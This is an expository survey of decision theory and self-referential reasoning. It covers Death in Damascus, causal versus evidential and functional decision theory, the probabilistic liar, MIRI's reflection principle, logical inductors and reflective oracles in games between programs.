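In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares defended functional decision theory's answer, which is that the man can expect to meet Death wherever he goes, so he may as well stay in Damascus and save the cost of the camel. A program that reasons this way does not keep reversing its decision, so it needs no ratification procedure, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as an advantage of their theory.

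A causal decision theorist will reply that the man who stays in Damascus is making a terrible mistake, because he is 99% sure that Death is there and he could take the camel outside to Aleppo, which is probably safe. The defender of functional decision theory answers that if he were the sort of man to take the camel, the book would say Aleppo. They disagree about which facts to hold fixed while imagining a different choice, and the story doesn't settle which of them is right.

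The answer also depends on how Death makes his predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors that model an agent's reasoning from things that merely correlate with what the agent does, such as a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Suppose Death has noticed that men born in certain villages nearly always flee, and predicts from the man's birthplace instead of modeling his reasoning. Functional decision theory should then treat Death's location as fixed, as CDT does, and the same instability seems to return. EDT stays in Damascus in both versions, as long as the man's choice is still evidence of where Death is.

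### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

So far the man has had credences about his own choice. Wolfgang Spohn denied in 1977 that a decision model should include any, and Isaac Levi later defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, repeats the main reason. An agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires, and may well then believe that it will do what it intends, but this belief comes from the intention and so can't help form it.

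A second argument starts from the idea that the bets a person would accept reveal their credences. If someone offers me a bet that pays well if I have tea, the bet gives me a reason to have tea. My willingness to bet therefore reflects how much I want tea compared with the winnings, not any prior opinion about what I will drink.

If Spohn and Levi are right, the man's back-and-forth in Damascus can't start. Leaning towards Aleppo gives him no evidence about where Death is, so *q* doesn't change and CDT gives a single answer. But it is hard to see what *q* could be based on, since all the man knows about the book is that it contains a good prediction of his own choice, and he isn't allowed to predict that choice. The regret also remains, because once he has decided, even on this view he can believe that he will do as he intends, and so that Death is probably in the city he has chosen, and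 he can still reconsider if the camel hasn't left.

Włodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The betting argument shows at most that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's credences about its own choices, which the agent could still have. The thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction is harder to believe for programs, because a program can estimate its next choice from a record of its past ones while it deliberates.

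The restriction still makes some sense, because an EDT agent that is already certain it will stay gives going probability zero, and so has no expected utility conditional on going. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with observing that one can get such an agent to do anything by choosing its starting beliefs. By 2012, Spohn had come to think that the agent's decision can be a common cause of the act and the prediction, and that causal decision theorists should therefore take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The same reasoning would presumably lead the man to stay in Damascus.

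### Paying for an expected loss

A causal decision theorist can say that the man in Damascus is just unlucky, because nearly everyone in his position dies whatever theory they follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a case where this excuse fails, because the agent can walk away without losing anything.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows it. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average it is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25.

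CDT nevertheless recommends buying a box. The contents are already fixed, so according to CDT he should use the credences he has before taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box and the second. The first box holds money with probability 1 − *p*₁ and the second with probability 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to at most 1, at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding money. He values that box at $1.50 or more, which gives an expected profit of at least $0.50, so he buys it. After choosing it, he believes, as the seller does, that it is probably empty. EDT and functional decision theory both recommend buying nothing.

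The seller doesn't need to be good at predicting the buyer's choice. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one of them at $1.01 or more, but the box he takes contains about 99 cents on average.

A further offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays, although he could have turned down both offers and kept all his money.

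Causal decision theorists could reply that a true CDT agent would be unpredictable, but Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a deterministic program with known source code could then never count as following CDT. Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes would earn money on average if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and a seller who sees the buyer toss one could empty both boxes.

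The buyer could also act on Tuesday according to the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. This saves the $0.20, because buying nothing beats paying to cancel, but it makes no difference when there is only one offer. It also makes the advice depend on trivial matters. Suppose someone decides whether to eat a peppermint shortly before the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies him. Under this rule he should later take one box, because he would have committed himself to doing so when he made the peppermint decision. If he had no such earlier decision to make, he should take both boxes.

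A buyer with imprecise probabilities does better. He considers several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this rule makes him pessimistic in general, and he can turn down both sides of a bet even though, on any single distribution, at least one side must be worth taking. On balance, the buyer's case seems to count more heavily against ordinary CDT than Death in Damascus does.

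### Offers that reward an irrational choice

Sometimes the judgment that a choice is rational gives an agent reason not to make it. Roy Sorensen, following Skyrms, describes such a case in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Rational Self-Denial* (2010). Suppose a $1,000 prize lies in whichever of two boxes a predictor expects a rational agent to leave behind, and box B comes with a bonus. If the bonus makes B the only rational choice, the prize must be in box A, so an agent who knows this should take A instead. Sorensen asks whether taking A can be right when the bonus is $900. The EDT agent takes B and gets the $900. The CDT agent, once it has settled on B, expects $1,000 from A and changes its mind.

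Robert Koons discusses an even more direct case, which builds on earlier work by Haim Gaifman. Rowena offers Columbus either box A, which is empty, or box B, which contains $100. She promises him a further $1,000 if he chooses irrationally. Both reason perfectly, she keeps her promises, and each knows these things about the other. Let a choice be irrational if it brings less money than the alternative. There are four ways to apply the word:

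| Irrational choices | A brings | B brings | Worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 | A |
| Only A | $1,000 | $100 | B |
| Only B | $0 | $1,100 | A |
| Both | $1,000 | $1,100 | A |

The first and last columns disagree in every row. Taking A is irrational if and only if it isn't, so this is a liar paradox about choice that involves no predictor.

Koons, in *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality* (1992), argues that a logical paradox of this kind lies behind several puzzles in game theory, especially those about agents who try to build a reputation. He solves it by making the key terms depend on context, much as some logicians do with "true" in the liar paradox. Gaifman, in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), also draws on the analogy with truth. He proposes a principle of acyclicity, which blocks self-referring reasoning about what it is rational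 to choose, and defends it on grounds of coherence, not just because it removes the paradoxes.

Either approach suggests that whether a choice is "irrational" in Rowena's sense must be settled before counting her bonus. By that standard, taking A is irrational because it forgoes $100. Columbus can then take A, collect $1,000, and be rational by a second standard that does count the bonus. As with Tarski's levels of truth, the contradiction disappears, but no single notion of a rational act covers every offer, because someone could always make a new offer that refers to the second standard.

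An agent can create the problem for itself, without Rowena. Schwarz considers someone whose only basic desire is to avoid maximising expected utility, and who is certain of this. Arguably all his options then have the same expected utility, so whatever he does maximises it, and he can't get what he wants.

Causal decision theorists often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality too. Schwarz, in a critique of functional decision theory, describes people who take one box as irrational but rich. That claim is at least coherent, because the predictor pays for taking one box whether or not that is rational. Rowena, however, can't work out what she owes until she knows which choice was irrational.

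## Probabilities for statements about one's own probabilities

The man in Damascus could not settle on a credence about where Death was waiting, because each credence led him to a decision that undermined it. A single sentence can cause the same trouble. Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a sentence φ, and suppose the agent's language also has a symbol P for these probabilities. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence G for which

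G ↔ P⌜G⌝ < 1/2.

In English, G amounts to "My probability for this sentence is below one half". Philosophers call it the probabilistic liar. One might expect probabilities to help with the liar, since an agent that can neither accept nor reject a sentence could give it a value in between. But they don't help if the agent knows exactly what its own probabilities are. The contradiction needs two assumptions:

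- Coherence: the agent's probabilities obey the usual axioms, so theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and provably equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- Exact introspection: if the agent's probability for a sentence is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is, and if it is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of that.

The derivation is short:

1. G is provably equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1/2, so by coherence the two have the same probability.
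2. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By introspection the agent is certain of this, so P⌜G⌝ < 1/2 has probability 1. Then P(G) is 1, which is not below 1/2.
3. Suppose P(G) is 1/2 or more. The agent is certain of this too, so P⌜G⌝ < 1/2 has probability 0. Then P(G) is 0, which is not 1/2 or more.

Some beliefs affect their own truth without being paradoxical. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses two examples from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so if her credence that she will get the promotion is *x*, her chance of getting it is 1 − *x*. A credence of 1/2 then matches the chance. James has to jump across a chasm in the Alps, and his chance of making it equals his credence that he will, so every credence matches. Alice has a stable credence because her chance falls continuously from 1 to 0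 as her credence rises from 0 to 1, so the two must be equal at some point. G has no stable credence because it is true for every credence below 1/2 and false from 1/2 upwards, so its truth value drops from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the credence.

Weaker assumptions about introspection also lead to contradiction. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) uses a sentence λ equivalent to "I am not certain of λ", and its only assumption about introspection is that an agent who is certain of something is certain that it is certain. If the agent were certain of λ, it would be certain that it was certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. A coherent agent cannot be certain both of λ and that λ is false, so the agent is not certain of λ. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the argument proves λ, and an agent that is certain of whatever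 its principles prove must also be certain of λ.

This second argument works only if the principle of introspection is one of the agent's own axioms. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, it doesn't rule out an agent that is in fact always certain of its certainties but can't use that general claim in a proof. Similarly, the knower paradox arose from putting a guarantee of the list's accuracy on the list itself.

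### Accepting incoherence

Some philosophers would rather give up the probability axioms than introspection. A common defence of the axioms is that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the facts turn out. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Michael Caie objected in 2013 that this comparison keeps the facts fixed while the credences vary, although the truth of a sentence like G depends on the credences. He thought an agent should consider how accurate each set of credences would be if the agent adopted it.

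If the agent gives credence 1/2 to both G and not-G, then G is false and her inaccuracy is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. No coherent pair of credences does better. But if she keeps her credence in G at 1/2 and raises her credence in not-G to 1, G is still false and her inaccuracy drops to 1/4, the lowest that any pair can reach. The most accurate agent therefore has credences in G and not-G that add up to 1.5.

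Catrin Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) shows that this standard demands much more than Caie's case suggests. It can require an agent to have negative credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, and to be wrong about her own credences. The last requirement is especially awkward for anyone who gave up coherence to keep introspection. The requirements also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. Campbell-Moore suggests instead that an agent should use her current credences to judge the ones she is considering.

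This looks a lot like the dispute between CDT and EDT over what to hold fixed. Caie's standard also has an odd result for James. If his credence that he will make the jump equals his chance of making it, he can be perfectly accurate by being certain that he will make it or by being certain that he will fall, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the first.

A second defence of the axioms is that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair by her own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Caie proposed changing this test in the same way, by counting only the losses that could occur if the agent had the credences being tested. Campbell-Moore replies that an agent shouldn't use her credences as betting odds in a case like this. That seems sensible for G, since whoever sets the odds also decides who wins the bet.

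### Adapting theories of truth

Campbell-Moore's own constructions start from theories of the ordinary liar. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* extends Kripke's method of assigning truth values in stages to a collection of possible worlds, each with its own probabilities over the worlds. A claim about a probability gets a truth value once enough of the sentences it depends on have theirs. G never gets a truth value, so it has the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of a single probability. Even "G or not G" doesn't get probability 1, which violates the usual axioms. Introspection holds in a modified form that uses a truth predicate, roughly "if it is *true* that my probability is such-and-such, then I am certain of it", so it doesn't apply when the claim about my probability has no truth value.

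Another version restores "G or not G" with supervaluation, a different idea from Kripke. A sentence counts as true if it is true under every acceptable way of filling in the missing truth values. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) describes this as a way to recover truths that hold merely because of the logical relations between sentences. Applied to probability, supervaluation gives the agent, like the cautious buyer of the seller's boxes, a set of ordinary probability functions instead of one. Philosophers usually defend such imprecise probabilities by pointing to poor evidence. Campbell-Moore defends them because they let an agent talk about its own probabilities without contradiction.

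Her third approach keeps both classical logic and precise probabilities but does not give a final answer. It starts with any guess about the agent's probabilities, works out which sentences are true on that guess, revises the probabilities to fit, and repeats. One way to revise them, which extends an idea of Leitgeb's, is to set a sentence's probability to the share of earlier stages at which it was true. If the first guess for G is 0, G is true, so its share becomes 1, which makes it false. Its share then falls to 1/2 and then to 1/3, which makes it true again. The share approaches 1/2, but the truth value never stops changing. The revisions continue past every finite stage, and it is hard to say that any stage gives the correct probabilities.

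### Suspending judgment

Bowen thinks that a rational agent should suspend judgment about G, since she could work out from any precise credence whether G is true, and would then have reason to abandon that credence. Suspending judgment differs from having a credence of 1/2, which means thinking G is exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin. On Bowen's account, someone who suspends judgment doesn't think G is more likely than heads, less likely, or equally likely. Bowen represents this attitude with a set of credences, and counts as the agent's beliefs only the comparisons that hold for every credence in the set.

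An agent with a set of credences still faces a strengthened liar, such as "Every credence in my set for this sentence is below one half." If she suspends judgment, with some credences below one half and some above it, the sentence is false, and she can see that it is. For such problems, Bowen proposes that it should be indeterminate which set of credences the agent has, and represents this indeterminacy with a set of sets of credences. Another sentence can then refer to that indeterminacy, and Bowen repeats the remedy one level up. Her solution is systematic, but it has the same drawback as Tarski's levels, because no single attitude suits every sentence of this kind.

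Campbell-Moore reaches a related position in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, where she looks for indeterminate states that don't undermine themselves. For G, one such state consists of the credences 0 and 1 together. An agent with credence 0 should move to 1, and an agent with credence 1 should move to 0, so neither credence is stable alone, but the pair is stable because each move leads to the other member. This removes the instability but is little help to a program that needs a single number to calculate an expected utility.

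### Almost exact self-knowledge

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep precise probabilities and the probability axioms by making introspection very slightly inexact. They developed it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

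Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P⌜φ⌝ < *b*) = 1.

The intervals are open, meaning they don't include their endpoints. If the agent's probability for rain is 0.3, the agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on for every positive rational margin. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

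For G, this leaves only one possible value:

1. Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The agent is certain of this, so it is certain that G is false, and P(G) is 0. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. The agent is certain of this, so it is certain that G is true, and P(G) is 1. This is also a contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that its probability for G is within any rational margin of 1/2, but the principle doesn't tell it whether the probability is below 1/2.

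Since G is equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1/2, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the claim that its own probability for G is below 1/2. Any shortfall would have to be infinitesimal, meaning smaller than every positive rational number. For a threshold *p* other than 1/2, the same argument gives a probability of exactly *p*.

The error matters when the threshold is 1. The sentence becomes "My probability for this sentence is below 1", and the agent has to give it probability 1, so it is certain of something false. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* uses this sentence to show why the principle can't also hold in reverse. If being certain that a probability lies in some range guaranteed that it did, the agent's probability would have to be both 1 and below 1.

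The agent is certain that its probability for this sentence is below 1, and for every positive whole number *n* it is certain that the gap is less than 1/*n*. Logicians call such a collection of claims ω-inconsistent. No finite part of it is contradictory, but the claims can't all be true of the ordinary numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues extend the probability axioms to infinite sums and get a theory that is consistent and reliable about ordinary mathematics but also ω-inconsistent. Greg Restall found a similar fault in a theory of truth with degrees between 0 and 1, in which the liar sentence is exactly half true. Hartry Field set that theory aside for this reason, but *Infinitesimally False* argues that he was too hasty.

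### Why such probabilities exist

The argument about G shows what G's probability would have to be, but it doesn't show that any assignment of probabilities satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence at once. The proof that such an assignment exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

The construction starts with the set of all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms of some fixed theory. For each assignment Q in this set, some statements of the form "the probability of φ lies between *a* and *b*" are true when "the probability" refers to Q. The set f(Q) consists of the assignments that give probability 1 to all of those statements. An assignment Q satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to f(Q), because it then gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about itself.

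Kakutani's theorem guarantees such an assignment if three conditions hold. First, each f(Q) must have a member. It does, because one can interpret the symbol P as Q. Second, any mixture of two members of f(Q) must also be a member. This holds because a mixture gives probability 1 to every statement to which both members give probability 1. Third, if assignments Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and members of f(Q₁), f(Q₂), … approach some assignment R, then R must belong to f(Q), which is a kind of continuity.

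This last condition requires open intervals. If Q gives φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, so does every assignment close enough to Q, and the certainties those assignments require carry over to the limit. If the intervals included their endpoints, the condition could fail. For example, the sequence of probabilities 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on approaches 0.5. Every assignment in the sequence requires certainty that the probability is above 0.5, but the limit would require certainty that it is at most 0.5. Reflective oracles, described in a later section, use the same theorem to deal with programs that predict one another.

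The 2013 theorem proves that the probabilities exist but gives no way to find them, so it describes an ideal and not an algorithm. Other ideals are even harder to attain. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that arithmetic can't define, for every sentence of the language, a probability function of the type that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed. Their functions give probability 1 to all truths of arithmetic, so defining one would also define arithmetical truth.

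### What the agent cannot believe about itself

An agent that satisfies the reflection principle can't believe that it does. It must give probability 0 to the sentence R, "My probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle". In R, the principle is a general claim in the agent's own language, often called the inner reflection principle.

To see why, suppose P(R) is positive, and take a sentence H equivalent to "My probability for 'H and R' is less than half my probability for R".

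1. Suppose R is true. If the probability of "H and R" were less than half that of R, the agent would be certain of this, by reflection. It would then be certain of H, and "H and R" would be exactly as probable as R. This is a contradiction.
2. If the probability of "H and R" were more than half that of R, the agent would be certain that H is false. "H and R" would then have probability 0, which is again a contradiction.
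3. So if R is true, the probability of "H and R" is exactly half that of R, which makes H false. This gives a proof that H and R are not both true.
4. The agent therefore gives "H and R" probability 0. Since P(R) is positive, reflection makes the agent certain that its probability for "H and R" is less than half its probability for R.
5. But that is H. So the agent is certain of H, and "H and R" is as probable as R, which is more than 0. This contradicts line 4.

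The agent assigns probability 0 to its own reliability, so no later evidence can confirm it through ordinary conditioning. Allowing an infinitesimal error avoids the problem caused by G, but not the problem caused by general claims the agent makes about itself.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A real program also can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a program that hasn't yet calculated the digit should presumably give a 7 a probability of about one in ten. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a computable way to assign and revise such probabilities, which also handles sentences about the probabilities themselves. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it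 as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If a φ-share costs 30 cents on day *n*, the program's probability for φ on that day is 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. For example, on day *n* it might publish all the theorems of PA with proofs of at most *n* characters. The aim is for the prices to predict which sentences the process will publish.

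A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time needed to compute day *n*'s trades grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On any day, the trader's holdings could have any value logically compatible with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

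This criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. Some combinations of bets may still exploit the program, as long as no efficient strategy can keep finding them. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one requirement. For example, the prices become coherent in the limit. Also, if nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

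The definition of a trader also requires that the number of shares it buys vary continuously with the prices. Self-reference makes this condition essential. Suppose that every day has its own liar sentence: "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." Let a trader buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents, and sell one share otherwise. At a price of 49 cents the sentence is true, so the trader makes 51 cents. At a price of 50 cents the sentence is false, so the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. This trader gains at least 50 cents a day whatever the market does, so if such traders were allowed, no market could be a logical inductor.

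A continuous trader can't change abruptly from buying to selling. It might buy a full share at 49 cents, sell a full share at 51 cents, and shift gradually in between. At 50 cents it would trade nothing, so it would gain nothing. For any continuous trader, there are prices at which it can't make money, and the construction of a logical inductor depends on this. Each day the algorithm combines the trades of a growing set of possible traders into one large trader and searches for prices that this large trader can't profit from.

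### The price of a paradox

For a fixed threshold *p* between 0 and 1, there is a sentence for each day *n* that reads "The logical inductor's probability for this sentence on day *n* is below *p*". The probability that the inductor assigns to the *n*th sentence on day *n* tends to *p* as *n* grows.

This is because a trader could otherwise make unlimited profit at limited risk. Let *p* be 50 cents, and suppose the price on the relevant day is below 45 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy a full share when the price is 45 cents or less, nothing at 46 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between. It buys only when the price is below 50 cents, so every sentence it buys is true, and it makes at least 54 cents per full share. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it never has more than a dollar at risk, but its gains grow without limit. So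 in a logical inductor, the price can be below 45 cents only finitely often. The same argument applies to 49 cents or 49.9 cents, and a trader that sells shares keeps the price from staying too high.

A logical inductor is therefore uncertain which side of the threshold its price is on. This is consistent with a more general theorem about its self-knowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The inductor gives a probability close to 1 to a price being in some range if the price is inside by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. Over time, the margin shrinks to zero and these probabilities converge to 1 and 0. Closer to the edge of the range than the margin, the theorem allows any probability.

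The same paper gives an example with a human. Someone asks you how likely it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you expect your credence at ten o'clock to be well below 80%, you should now be confident in the claim, and if you expect it to be well above, you should doubt the claim. You should instead expect your credence to be extremely close to 80%, and the truth of the claim to depend on some tiny detail of your state of mind that you can't predict. At one minute past ten, someone with a precise enough record of your credence could look up the answer.

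A logical inductor can also find out later whether such a sentence is true. Once the deductive process has computed the price on day *n*, the price of that day's sentence moves towards $1 or $0. But in the 2013 logic, the probability of G stays at 1/2 forever, because G isn't about the agent's probability at a particular time. Including a date in the sentence also lets us ask how far a logical inductor should trust its later prices, a question related to the procrastination paradox.

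Logical inductors relax both assumptions behind the original contradiction. On any given day their prices may violate the probability axioms, and their estimates of those prices are inexact. A computer can, in principle, calculate the prices, which is the advantage over the 2013 logic.

In practice it can't do so to any useful extent. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing resources and their results hold only in the limit or with weak guarantees about how soon they take effect. The theorem about the daily liar doesn't restrict the price on any particular day, so the first million prices could be arbitrary. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, or make any other decisions. An agent that uses the algorithm's prices to choose between acts needs a further rule, and one natural rule still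 leads to a bad choice on Troll Bridge.

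## Reflective oracles: random answers where no fixed answer is consistent

The contrary program obtains a prediction of its own answer and gives the opposite, so no predictor that always gives a definite answer can be right about it. A device that sometimes answers at random can avoid this problem. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define such a device and prove that it could consistently answer questions about all programs, including those that consult it.

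In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while running, and that may answer questions no program could answer alone. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, tells whether any ordinary program ever stops. Two programs that both consult a halting oracle can't use it to predict each other, because it covers only programs that don't use it.

A reflective oracle does cover them. The programs in question can toss coins with any rational bias, and they can put questions to the oracle. Each question names a program M and a rational number *p*, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above *p*. Suppose first that M always stops and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such M and *p*:

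- If M outputs 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below *p*, the oracle always answers no.

When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds. Its answers to different calls are independent, even if the question is the same.

Programs that may run forever give the oracle more freedom. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for every *p* below 0.3 and no for every *p* above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. In effect, it can treat the remaining 0.2 as part of the probability of either output.

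### A program that contradicts the oracle

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

1. If *x* is below 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so *x* is 1, which is a contradiction.
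2. If *x* is above 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, so *x* is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If *x* is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is the borderline case, where the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question yes or no with equal probability. If M's question uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, then by the same argument the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, which makes M output 1 with probability 0.3.

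The probabilistic liar also has probability exactly 1/2, but there the agent could not be certain of the exact probability it assigned. Here anyone can know that M's probability is 1/2. M still can't make the oracle wrong, because each call returns only a yes or a no, not the probability of that answer.

Suppose a program asks the oracle about its own output, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or each half the time. This is a version of the truth-teller, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which answer is right. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about programs like this one.

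### Why such an oracle exists

For the program that contradicts the oracle, a graph shows why a consistent answer exists. The horizontal axis is the actual probability that the oracle answers yes, and the vertical axis is the probability of a yes that the definition then requires. The graph is at 1 to the left of 1/2 and at 0 to the right. The oracle is consistent where the two probabilities are equal, which is where the graph meets the diagonal. If the oracle had to give one fixed answer in the borderline case, the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it. But at 1/2 the definition permits every probability from 0 to 1, which adds a vertical line that joins the two parts of the graph and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

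A full oracle has to satisfy infinitely many such requirements at once, and its answers about one program can change what other programs do. Fallenstein and colleagues handle this with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which was also used for the 2013 result on reflective probabilities. They consider tables that list the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. Each table has a set of permitted revisions. In a revised table, the oracle's answers must fit the programs' probabilities in the old table, and each program's probability must fit its next step of computation. For example, if the next step is a fair coin toss, the program's probability must be the average of the probabilities for the two states it could reach. The theorem guarantees that some table is among its own permitted revisions, and such a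 table describes a reflective oracle.

This proof gives no method for finding the table, but there is one in a simple case. If the programs in a finite set make a limited number of calls and ask only about programs in that set, Fallenstein and colleagues can translate the problem into a game with finitely many players. Any procedure that solves the game also provides suitable answers.

### Games between programs that know each other's code

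The 2015 paper was meant to let a program treat other players as an ordinary part of its surroundings. Classical game theory lists the players separately, although in the real world they are physical objects like rocks or clouds. Dropping the list causes trouble in games like Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup his opponent has poisoned by guessing what the opponent expects him to guess.

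With a reflective oracle, an agent that follows CDT needs only a single question. Suppose it can take act 0 or act 1, and let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the utilities that result, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write a program E that simulates the world once with each act and then outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. For example, suppose act 0 brings $20 and act 1 brings $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

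The simulated world may contain other agents of the same design, and their simulations may contain the first agent. This doesn't cause an endless regress, because no agent runs its own E. Each agent asks one question about E and then acts, so any program that simulates it gets a result.

In Matching Pennies, if the second player chose heads more than half the time, the oracle would make the first player always choose heads. It would then make the second player always choose tails, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the second player favours tails, or if the first player favours either side, so both must choose each side half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this design always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium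 of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

That second half of the theorem shows how much depends on the oracle. Suppose two programs are driving towards each other, and each must keep left or right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random, so that they crash half the time. All three oracles satisfy the definition, and the drivers calculate correctly with each one.

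A reflective oracle would also change Death in Damascus. Suppose Death is a program that wants to be in the same city as the man, and both consult the same oracle. In equilibrium the man goes to Aleppo half the time and Death waits there 49.5% of the time, so the man survives half the time. He no longer regrets his choice, because it gives him no information about where Death is. But Death is no longer 99% reliable, so this does not solve the original problem. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition to ratification, the requirement that an act still look best once the agent knows it will choose that act.

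### Leaving room for each other's best strategies

Players usually don't know each other's code and have to learn what the others are doing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the others' possible strategies, updates them after every round, and always plays a best reply to her current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, then play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

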